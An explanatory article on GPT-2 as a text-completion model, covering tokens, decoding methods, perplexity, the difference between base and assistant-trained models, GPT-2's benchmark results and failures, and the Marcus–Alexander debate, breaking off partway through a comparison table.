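# GPT-2 as a text-completion model, and how base language models differ from assistant-trained chat models

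## What is a text-completion model, and what is a chat model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. Text is generated by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next piece and add it to the passage. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and trained only to continue text from web pages. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model returns more text, called the completion.

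The systems most people know, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take messages and return answers. Like GPT-2, they start with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next piece of a very large body of text well. A model with pre-training and no assistant training is called a base model, or completion model. Developers then apply post-training, which covers all later training, most of which aims to make the model a useful assistant. The result is called a chat model, assistant-trained model or instruct model.

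### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. This method starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, and merges frequent neighbouring sequences into new tokens. Common words become one token and rare words become several, and the model can take any string of characters as input. On its own, the method added many versions of "dog" to the vocabulary, each with a different punctuation mark attached, so the researchers blocked merges between different classes of character. The final vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

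For any prompt, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these form the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication. For a text x made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the product rule is

p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n,

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a model has the prompt "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, then "and" 0.25, then "slept" 0.125 (all three numbers are invented). The continuation "mat and slept" has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. The rule is an exact identity of probability theory and involves no approximation, which is why a model that only ever predicts one token ahead still defines a probability for every possible text. It also explains why raw text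 is enough to train on. Each position in each document supplies its own correct answer, namely the token that actually came next, and training raises the probability of that token.

### From probabilities to text

The model generates text in a loop. It computes the distribution over next tokens, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and the program appends that token to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. The number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens. They also note that the deliberate randomness comes from the decoder. Under controlled conditions, the model gives the same scores for the same prompt every time.

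The simplest decoder, called greedy, always takes the most probable token, which works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested beam search, a related but more thorough method that keeps several candidate continuations going and looks for the most probable one overall. They gave the second-largest GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search repeated the name of Mexico's national university over and over, while drawing at random from the full distribution produced incoherent text about cattle and lunch. The researchers traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often enough to derail a passage.

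Practical decoders therefore reshape or cut the distribution before they draw from it. Three methods matter for what follows.

- **Temperature**, written T, divides every score z before the softmax step, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T). A value below 1 concentrates probability on the leading tokens, and a value above 1 spreads it out.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1.
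- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales in the same way.

A small example shows how all three work. Suppose only four tokens can follow "The cat sat on the", with the invented probabilities in the second column below. Dividing the scores by 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling. The squares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.345. Dividing each square by 0.345 gives the third column.

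| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 (T = 1) | Nucleus, p = 0.8 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.167 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

To draw a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that range. Suppose the number is 0.62. At temperature 1, "mat" covers 0 to 0.5 and "floor" covers 0.5 to 0.75, so the decoder picks "floor". At temperature 0.5, "mat" covers 0 to 0.725, so the decoder picks "mat". The model then predicts the next token from a different prompt in each case, so the rest of the two texts may differ too.

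Top-k and nucleus sampling look similar in the table, but they behave differently when the shape of the distribution changes. After "The capital of France is", a model might assign a probability of 0.95 to "Paris". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 would then keep only that token, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep a second token that is probably wrong. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because a fixed k is too small when hundreds of words would fit and too large when only one would.

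Lowering the temperature or raising it a little does not always change the output much. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows three answers to a request for an unconventional cat name at each of three temperatures. All six answers at 0.2 and 0.7 contained the name "Sir Whiskerflame". Other names, including "Zorblax" and "SpaghettiOs", appeared only at 1.4.

### Perplexity, entropy and calibration

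Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The calculation averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, reverses the sign and exponentiates. For "mat and slept" above, the perplexity is (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Per-token figures are hard to compare between models whose vocabularies split text differently, so Radford and colleagues averaged over each benchmark's own unit, usually a word, a byte or a character.

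Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it can be calculated without any actual text to compare with. For the four tokens at temperature 1, it is −Σ p log₂ p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32 ≈ 1.74 bits. At temperature 0.5, it falls to about 1.19 bits. Entropy over four tokens can range from 0 bits, when one token is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good prediction, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong token has low entropy but very high perplexity on that text.

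A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, tokens to which it gives a probability of about 0.7 should actually come next about 70% of the time, and the same should hold at other levels of confidence. A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily skilled. On a multiple-choice test whose answers fall evenly on A, B, C and D, a model that always gave each letter 25% would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

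*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) cites strong theoretical and experimental evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. This covers multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer, but it doesn't directly cover long answers, since many different strings of tokens can have the same meaning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) starts from earlier work finding that post-training tends to damage calibration.

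### One question, two models

The French company Mistral AI publishes some of its models both before and after assistant training, which allows a direct comparison. Its Ministral 3 family, from December 2025, includes Ministral-3-8B Base and Ministral-3-8B Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical paper, describes how Mistral made Instruct by training Base first on example answers and then on judgements of which of two answers was better. Mistral had made Base by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to reproduce the larger model's next-token probabilities.

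Mistral AI's sample code shows how the two kinds of model are used differently. The code in *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, the information page for a smaller base model, passes in an unfinished sentence about France and prints the model's continuation. The code in *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* passes in a list of messages, each labeled with its speaker.

A faculty member gave both 8B models the same requests at a temperature of 0.1 for the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026). One was "List three causes of World War I." The base model received only that sentence and continued it as a page from a homework-help website. The output has user names with ID numbers, timestamps from November 2013, a heading for one answer and an invitation to add another, but it names no cause of the war. The decoder nearly always picks the most likely token at such a low temperature,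 so this output is unlikely to be a sampling accident. Requests like this often appear at the top of homework-help pages, and the model had learned what those pages look like. On other prompts, the base model wrote more questions or fell into loops.

A base model can still answer factual questions correctly by continuing the text. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". Many documents have this form, and the likely next token in them is "Paris". After answering, the model may add a second question, because documents of this form usually contain more than one, or it may write both sides of a conversation.

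The instruct model received the same request inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The Ministral template distributed with Ollama, a program for running models, starts with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service. If the developer writes none, the template inserts several hundred words of default text, including the model's name, its maker and the current date. The user's question follows, with a marker before it and another after it. In the documents of this form that Mistral used for post-training, an answer follows the closing marker, so an answer is now the likely continuation. In the New Mexico comparison, the instruct model's replies included codes for bold type, headings and numbered lists.

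The template also determines how an answer ends. In the training conversations, a special end marker follows each assistant turn, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. GPT-2 had a comparable token, but it marked the end of a document. When the decoder picks the end marker, the program stops and waits for the user. If the user writes again, the program sends the whole exchange back to the model as one longer text. Unsloth, which makes training software, gives an example in its guide *Ministral 3*. A single string contains the question "What is 1+1?", the answer "2", the end marker and the next question, and the model continues from the string's last token.

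A chat model still generates text token by token, through the same loop as GPT-2. It differs in its training and in the format of its input. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, makes the same point. It adds that many templates end with a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and if a programmer leaves them out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Markers also differ between chat models, even between two made from the same base model, and using the wrong ones can make a model's answers much worse.

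The World War I example shows the contrast at its sharpest, partly because its maker chose a model that would show it clearly. The University of New Mexico's *How these artifacts were made* (2026) records that the first attempt used a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model also received bare prompts without a template, but its outputs looked so much like an assistant's answers that the project switched to Ministral.

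## What could GPT-2 do when prompted?

In 2019, researchers usually built a program to translate or summarize by training a separate system on thousands of examples with correct answers. Radford and colleagues tested whether a model trained only to continue web pages could already do such tasks when the prompt made the right answer a likely continuation. GPT-2 could do several of them to some degree. It matched some specially trained systems at answering questions about a passage, but its summaries scored barely higher than sentences picked at random.

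### The model and its training text

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second step processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score for each possible next token.

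Radford and colleagues trained four sizes. In their paper, the name GPT-2 refers to the largest.

| Parameters, as first published | Layers | Numbers in each token's list |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

OpenAI later corrected the three smaller parameter counts to 124, 355 and 774 million. In the smallest model, each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary has a starting list of 768 numbers, which takes about 39 million parameters in total. The 12 layers hold most of the other 85 million.

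All four models had a context of 1,024 tokens, twice that of OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. The context is the most text a model can use at once, including the prompt and what it has written so far. For GPT-2, that is a little under 800 English words.

The training text, WebText, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues considered Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, but found much of it unintelligible. Paying people to filter it would have cost too much, so they used Reddit's votes instead. They took all 45 million outbound links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for how well other users received a post. After they extracted the text, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, with no links from after December 2017. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test datasets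 draw on Wikipedia and the overlap could have confused the results.

When the researchers stopped training, all four GPT-2 models were still getting better at predicting text they had not seen. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend about three hours and $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

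### Why a text predictor might learn tasks

A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. For a translation system, the input might be an English sentence and the output a French one. A general system might have to translate or summarize the same English sentence, so it has to estimate p(output | input, task).

Some earlier systems handled this by giving each task its own components. Radford and colleagues built on an alternative from other researchers, which was to write the task in words as part of the text. A translation example then becomes a single string: the instruction "translate to french", the English text and the French text. The training loss of a language model on this string is the negative logarithm of its probability, and by the product rule it splits into three parts:

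−log p(task, input, output) = −log p(task) − log p(input | task) − log p(output | input, task)

The last part is exactly the loss that a system trained only to translate would minimize. A model that predicted such strings as well as possible would assign the right probabilities at every position, including those in the French text. It would therefore also be an ideal translator, even though nothing in its training marked which part of the string was the answer.

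This argument applies to a perfect predictor, and real training might never come close to one. In preliminary experiments with strings of this kind, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervised training. Most web pages also don't label their contents as task, input and output.

Some web pages happen to demonstrate tasks. Radford and colleagues found several passages in WebText where a writer translates between English and French. In one, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says that it's somewhat better in French, and the next word is "parfum". A model can predict that word more confidently if it has learned the French for "perfume". Another page follows "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" with the translation "[I'm not a fool]". The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognize and perform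 such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. This was why they wanted text from as many different kinds of page as possible.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested whether a user could get GPT-2 to do a task by writing text in which the answer normally comes next. The paper used a different form of prompt for each task and left the model's parameters unchanged.

### Answering questions about a passage

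CoQA is a set of passages, each with a conversation in which one person asks questions about the passage and another answers. Some questions, such as "Why?", make sense only given the earlier ones. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the passage, then the conversation so far with each question after "Q:" and each answer after "A:", and finally an "A:" with nothing after it. They used greedy decoding.

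GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a human answer. If the human answer is "Sweden" and the model's is "in Sweden", half of the model's words are in the human answer (a precision of 0.5), and all of the human's words are in the model's answer (a recall of 1). F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67, or 67 out of 100.

GPT-2's score of 55 matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers from CoQA. The best of the trained systems, based on Google's BERT model, came close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

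Two published examples show what the errors looked like. One passage describes a woman who lives in Sweden. Asked where she lived, GPT-2 answered "Stockholm", which the passage never mentions. The other passage describes the 2008 Olympic torch relay, which went up Mount Everest. The last question was whether they climbed any mountains, and GPT-2 answered "Everest". That is a sensible reply, but it shared no words with the four human answers, which were three "yes" and one "unknown".

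Larger models soon did much better with the same kind of training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a completion model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA without solved examples from other passages and 85.0 with them.

Recent base models don't always score higher than GPT-3, partly because word overlap is a poor measure of whether they understood the passage. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives word-overlap scores on CoQA of 74.1 for its own 32-billion-parameter base model and 12.4 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On multiple-choice CoQA questions, Gemma got 95.8% right and Olmo 96.4%. Gemma could evidently find the answers, so its low score probably reflects how it worded them or what it wrote after them.

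### Summarizing after "TL;DR:"

People on web forums often write "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They had GPT-2 write 100 tokens, sampling each from the two most probable tokens (top-k sampling with k = 2), and kept the first three sentences as the summary.

They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which compares a summary with one written by a person. The table gives the average of three ROUGE scores, based on shared words, shared pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order.

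| Method | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Best trained system | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| An older trained neural network | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2 was poor at summarizing articles. Measured only by word pairs shared with a reference summary, it scored 8.27, slightly below the 8.63 for sentences picked at random from the article. Copying the start of the article would have worked far better.

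The comparison with and without "TL;DR:" is more informative about the task-inference argument because only the hint changed. Adding it raised the score by 6.4 points. Without it, the most likely continuation of a news article is more of the article. The model had evidently learned that a different kind of text follows "TL;DR:", even though nobody had trained it specifically to summarize.

The published examples read like summaries, but their content is unreliable. One article is about a Yemeni family who fled their home as missiles fell. GPT-2's summary covers Yemen's civil war and a Saudi-led bombing campaign but leaves out the family. Another summary states in a single sentence that a submarine has a maximum depth of 984 feet and that it can reach the bottom of the ocean. Radford and colleagues noted that GPT-2 often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash, and tended to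 focus on the last part of the article.

### Translating from examples

For translation, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with a list of examples in the form "english sentence = french sentence". The last line stopped after the equals sign. GPT-2 continued the line, and the researchers took the first sentence it wrote as the translation.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reports GPT-2's translation results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than translating word by word with a dictionary that an earlier program had built without human translations. From French into English, it scored 11.5 and beat several systems that had also learned without paired translations, though the best system of that kind scored 33.5.

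The gap between the two directions makes sense for a model trained almost entirely on English. If GPT-2 recognized a few words in a French sentence, it could build a fluent English sentence around them. One test sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. GPT-2 translated it from French as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel." It seems to have matched "gratuite" (free) with "gratuity" and "travailler" (to work) with "travel" because the words look alike. When it translated the same sentence into French, the result was ungrammatical and ended by repeating "j'ai réussi" ("I succeeded").

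Even these weak scores surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. They ran a language detector over the data and found only about 10 MB of French, 0.025% of the total. Earlier systems that learned without paired translations typically used about 500 times as much French.

Later work supports the idea that accidental demonstrations teach models to translate. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model. The data contained over 30 million translated pairs in at least 44 languages, though nobody had deliberately included translation examples. In smaller experiments, such material substantially affected how well models translated. The effect shrank as models grew, so larger models may depend less on direct demonstrations.

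Training data is likely to include some translated text even when developers collect each language separately. For *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-2 in size, on nine languages to track how the ability to translate develops. They didn't deliberately add paired translations, but the data still contained small amounts.

Radford and colleagues called all their results zero-shot, meaning that they had not trained the model further on any of the tasks. The term now usually means that the prompt contains no solved examples. The translation prompts did contain solved examples, as did the prompts for factual questions without a passage, of which GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. Both would now be called few-shot. The CoQA prompts are less clear-cut, since any earlier answers in the conversation also showed the model what form an answer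 should take. Brown and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity in the term a year later and began to label results by the number of examples in the prompt.

### Choosing between possible answers

Researchers can also test a language model without having it generate text. They fill in each possible answer, have the model compute the probability of the resulting text, and count the most probable version as the model's answer.

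Radford and colleagues used this method for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. A reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers to tell which is meant, because grammar doesn't settle it. GPT-2 chose the correct object in both versions.

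GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the whole test. The previous record was 63.7%, people score at least 92%, and guessing would give about 50%. Because the test has only 273 questions, chance could shift a score by about five points in either direction. GPT-2 clearly did better than guessing, but the size of its improvement over the earlier record is less certain.

The Children's Book Test removes a word from a passage in a children's book and offers ten candidates. GPT-2 chose correctly for 93.3% of common nouns and 89.1% of named entities, such as characters and places. The previous records were 85.7% and 82.3%, and people scored 96% and 92%. Even the smallest of the four models beat both records. Larger models generally did better, but the 762-million-parameter model scored 93.45% on common nouns, slightly more than GPT-2.

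These tests are close to what GPT-2 was trained to do, since the correct answer only has to be the most probable one. The model also set records for plain text prediction on seven of the eight unfamiliar collections that the researchers tried. For example, its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 17.5, against a previous best of 18.3, even though WebText contained no Wikipedia pages. It did much worse than earlier systems on the eighth collection, where the sentences were in shuffled order and the preceding text gave little help.

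### Open-ended writing

GPT-2 became best known for a news story about unicorns. In the two-sentence prompt, a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with nine paragraphs in the style of a science report. Early on, the article describes the unicorns as "four-horned". It then quotes an invented evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, through to the end, where he suggests a DNA test to determine where the animals came from.

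Radford and colleagues chose this sample from ten drawn with top-k sampling at k = 40. OpenAI gave the number of tries for each sample in its announcement. A story about stolen nuclear material and a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings* each took one try. A speech by a resurrected President Kennedy and a rant against recycling each took 25. The samples show what GPT-2 could produce when a person picked the best result, and its typical output was worse.

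OpenAI called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the prompt. Given a sentence about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, it wrote a celebrity news page with a photo caption and the line "Scroll down for video". Another prompt read like a teacher's instruction: "For today's homework assignment, please describe the reasons for the US Civil War." GPT-2 responded with a rambling opinion column that began with an author's name. The column touched on slavery and states' rights and credited Thomas Jefferson with a well-known line by John Adams. As with the World War I request to a base model in 2026, the prompt set the topic, but the model continued the text as a kind of web page instead of following the instruction.

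Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) took a generous view of such samples, arguing that modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world and that GPT-2 had picked up a rudimentary understanding of the Civil War along with the conventions of many genres. The samples are much stronger evidence that GPT-2 had learned the conventions. The *Lord of the Rings* scene has the right characters, battle cries and solemn vows, but it places the dwarf Gimli "in the thick of the battle" and adds that he took no part in the fighting.

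Radford and colleagues also published completions they had not selected for quality. They gave the smallest model and the largest, GPT-2, 768 tokens from web pages outside the training data and had each write 256 more, which filled the context. One page contained short biographies of soldiers in the American Civil War. The smallest model soon ended the document and began a news report about Russia and Syria. GPT-2 stayed on topic much better, finishing the biography it had been given and starting another in the same format. But it still got basic facts wrong, describing a captain as "born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution", nearly half a century after the Revolutionary War ended.

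GPT-2 mostly did not copy from WebText, its training text. The researchers measured what percentage of the eight-token sequences in its completions also appeared in WebText. It was below 1% for most completions, compared with a median of 2.6% for real web articles that the model had not seen. The exceptions were texts that WebText repeated many times, such as the Gettysburg Address, which appeared about 40 times. GPT-2 could recite the speech when prompted with its first sentence and a half.

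OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. It gave no count to support this impression. OpenAI also said the model could do poorly on highly technical or obscure subjects.

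## What could GPT-2 not do, and why?

GPT-2 could produce a bad completion because the model had never learned something, because the decoder picked tokens badly, or because the prompt left open what kind of text should follow. Fixing missing knowledge requires more or better training, whereas a user can change the decoder or reword a prompt in minutes. Critics and admirers in 2019 and 2020 often argued from single outputs, where these causes are hard to tell apart.

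### Missing knowledge and skill

The best measurement of what GPT-2 knew comes from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. Radford and colleagues put a few example questions and their short answers in the prompt, followed by the test question, but no passage containing the answer. GPT-2 got 4.1% right, counting only exact matches with a reference answer. Systems that could search documents got 30 to 50%. The smallest of the four models did no better than a simple program that gives one fixed answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", and scores 1%.

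The questions are hard to answer from memory. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of them under the same conditions as GPT-2 and answered 14 correctly, or 17 by his more generous count.

GPT-2's probabilities were a good guide to which of its answers were right. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, 63.1% of its answers were correct. The paper lists the 30 most confident answers, and 22 of them are correct, although GPT-2 gave them an average probability of only 59%.

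Several of the eight errors on that list are the right kind of answer (a state, a person) and are closely associated with words in the question. Asked which state forms Montana's western border, GPT-2 answered "Montana". Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it answered "Janet Yellen", who had held the job herself. It named California as the largest state by land area and Peter Dinklage as the actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones*, though he plays a different character. Association is enough to get from *The Origin of Species* to Darwin, but not when the question asks for something with a particular relation to the thing it names, such as Montana's neighbour.

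GPT-2 also had trouble keeping a described world consistent. OpenAI's announcement of the model listed fires burning under water and unnatural changes of topic among its known failures. Slate Star Codex noted that in the *Lord of the Rings* sample, characters appear and vanish for no reason, the scene jumps from a battle to hobbits in Rivendell, and the number of Rings seems to switch between one and two. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* complained that the model couldn't reason with whatever understanding it had, citing a passage that supports recycling because recycling doesn't help the environment, then ends by opposing recycling.

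Some of this may be bad luck in sampling, because after a model generates one strange sentence, it will generate more like it. But the answers to Natural Questions are only a few tokens long, so poor sampling can't explain why GPT-2 got so few of them right.

### Why the most probable text repeats itself

GPT-2's loops have a different cause. Holtzman and colleagues used the second-largest GPT-2 to write 5,000 passages with each of several decoders. Each passage continued the opening of a held-out web page, up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured each set's perplexity under GPT-2 itself.

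| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop almost three quarters of the time. The search method was probably not at fault. As measured by perplexity, GPT-2 gave the human passages a much lower probability per token than the looping ones, so a better search for probable text would only move further from human writing.

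With 64 or more candidates, beam search on the two largest models returned no text for the unicorn prompt, because an empty continuation was the most probable one it found. Each extra token multiplies a passage's probability by a number below 1, so a very thorough search tends to favour short texts. This is also largely why beam search seemed to produce less repetitive text as the researchers increased the number of candidates.

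A biased coin shows why the most probable text can be so unlike ordinary text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence almost never occurs, because vastly more sequences have about 60 heads. Ordinary writing likewise contains occasional surprising words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is inherent in human communication, because people avoid stating the obvious. They concluded that larger models trained on the same objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

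The researchers also found that each time a phrase was repeated, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to repeating it again. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. It isn't obviously a prediction error, because a web page that has already repeated a line five times may well repeat it again. It becomes a problem when the decoder always picks the most likely token, because nothing will break the loop once it starts.

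The last row of the table does point to a fault in the model. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched human writing perfectly, text sampled from its full distribution would have had about the same perplexity as human text. Instead, the perplexity was nearly twice as high, because the model gave too much probability to unsuitable tokens and then had to continue from them. Nucleus sampling hides this fault by excluding the least likely tokens.

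Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues changed the training instead, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). Ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that came next. Their method adds a penalty, −log(1 − p(c)), for each token c that has already appeared in the passage and isn't the correct next one. The penalty is close to zero when p(c) is small and grows quickly as p(c) approaches 1, so the model learns to give earlier tokens a low probability unless they are correct. They wanted the model to work with beam search too, then the preferred decoder for tasks such as translation.

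Larger base models can still fall into loops. The Ministral base model that did so in the University of New Mexico comparison is five times as large as GPT-2.

### When the prompt doesn't state the task

The LAMBADA test measures how well a system predicts the last word of passages chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of earlier text to guess it. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, against 19% for earlier language models without special help. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were good continuations of the sentence but couldn't end it.

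Suppose a prompt ends with "When she opened the door, it was", and the missing final word is "Gabriel". A model might give the highest probability to "a", as in "a man she had never seen". That is a reasonable prediction for a web page, where the sentence could go on, and the prompt doesn't indicate that only one word remains.

The researchers then blocked stop words, which are very common words such as "a" and "the" that rarely end a sentence. Accuracy rose 10.6 points to 63.24%, eliminating between a fifth and a quarter of the errors. The filter didn't change the model's parameters, so the model already had the knowledge behind this gain. The earlier record of 59.23% had come from a different restriction, which allowed only words that had already appeared in the passage. That restriction would have hurt GPT-2, because 19% of the answers don't appear in the passage.

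The same thing can happen with any prompt. A completion model has to predict both what kind of document it is in and what comes next in such a document. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, kind),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of document. Imagine a model that would answer a question correctly 90% of the time in a quiz, but only 5% of the time in a rambling personal story. If the prompt makes a quiz 20% likely and a story 80% likely, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. An observer would see a model that is usually wrong, and rewording the prompt as a quiz would bring the figure to 90%.

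A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A successful prompt can also be weak evidence that the model has it, because someone who rewords a question until the right answer appears may have added a hint or got lucky.

### Marcus against Alexander

The best-known argument about GPT-2's limits concerned this problem. In February 2019, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence because it had picked up skills nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a phrase to its acronym and writing a sort of poetry. A researcher had dismissed the model as a pattern matcher that blends up the internet. Alexander replied that people also recombine what they have read, only more finely. In his comparison, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one rewords it, and someone who keeps only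 the underlying idea is no longer a plagiarist. He saw reasoning as a further skill that better pattern matchers could learn.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized GPT-2 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). He granted that it wrote fluently, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors. It could also complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But it failed with less famous places, and it couldn't follow a simple sequence of events. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had presented in December 2019. He concluded that the system had "no idea what it is talking about" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

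The examples reflected a disagreement about whether predicting text amounts to understanding it. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus answered that people often understand sentences they could never have predicted, such as a surprising line of Shakespeare. A model can predict that a number comes after "the total number is" without working out how many trophies are on the table.

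That distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that training on prediction can't teach a model to count. Training penalizes a model for predicting the wrong number, as well as for predicting a word that isn't a number. But passages where the exact total matters are rare, and a weak model can probably improve its predictions more easily by learning grammar and common associations first. This would explain why GPT-2 so often gave a wrong answer of the right type.

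In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar example of each, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's wording.

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2 | Newer GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | five | three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | in a tower in England | in my purse |
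| A water bottle breaks, leaving roughly | 6 to 8 drops of beer | a third of a litre |
| Drinking bottles of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you probably die |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | it tends to cramp up | it tends to bleed |
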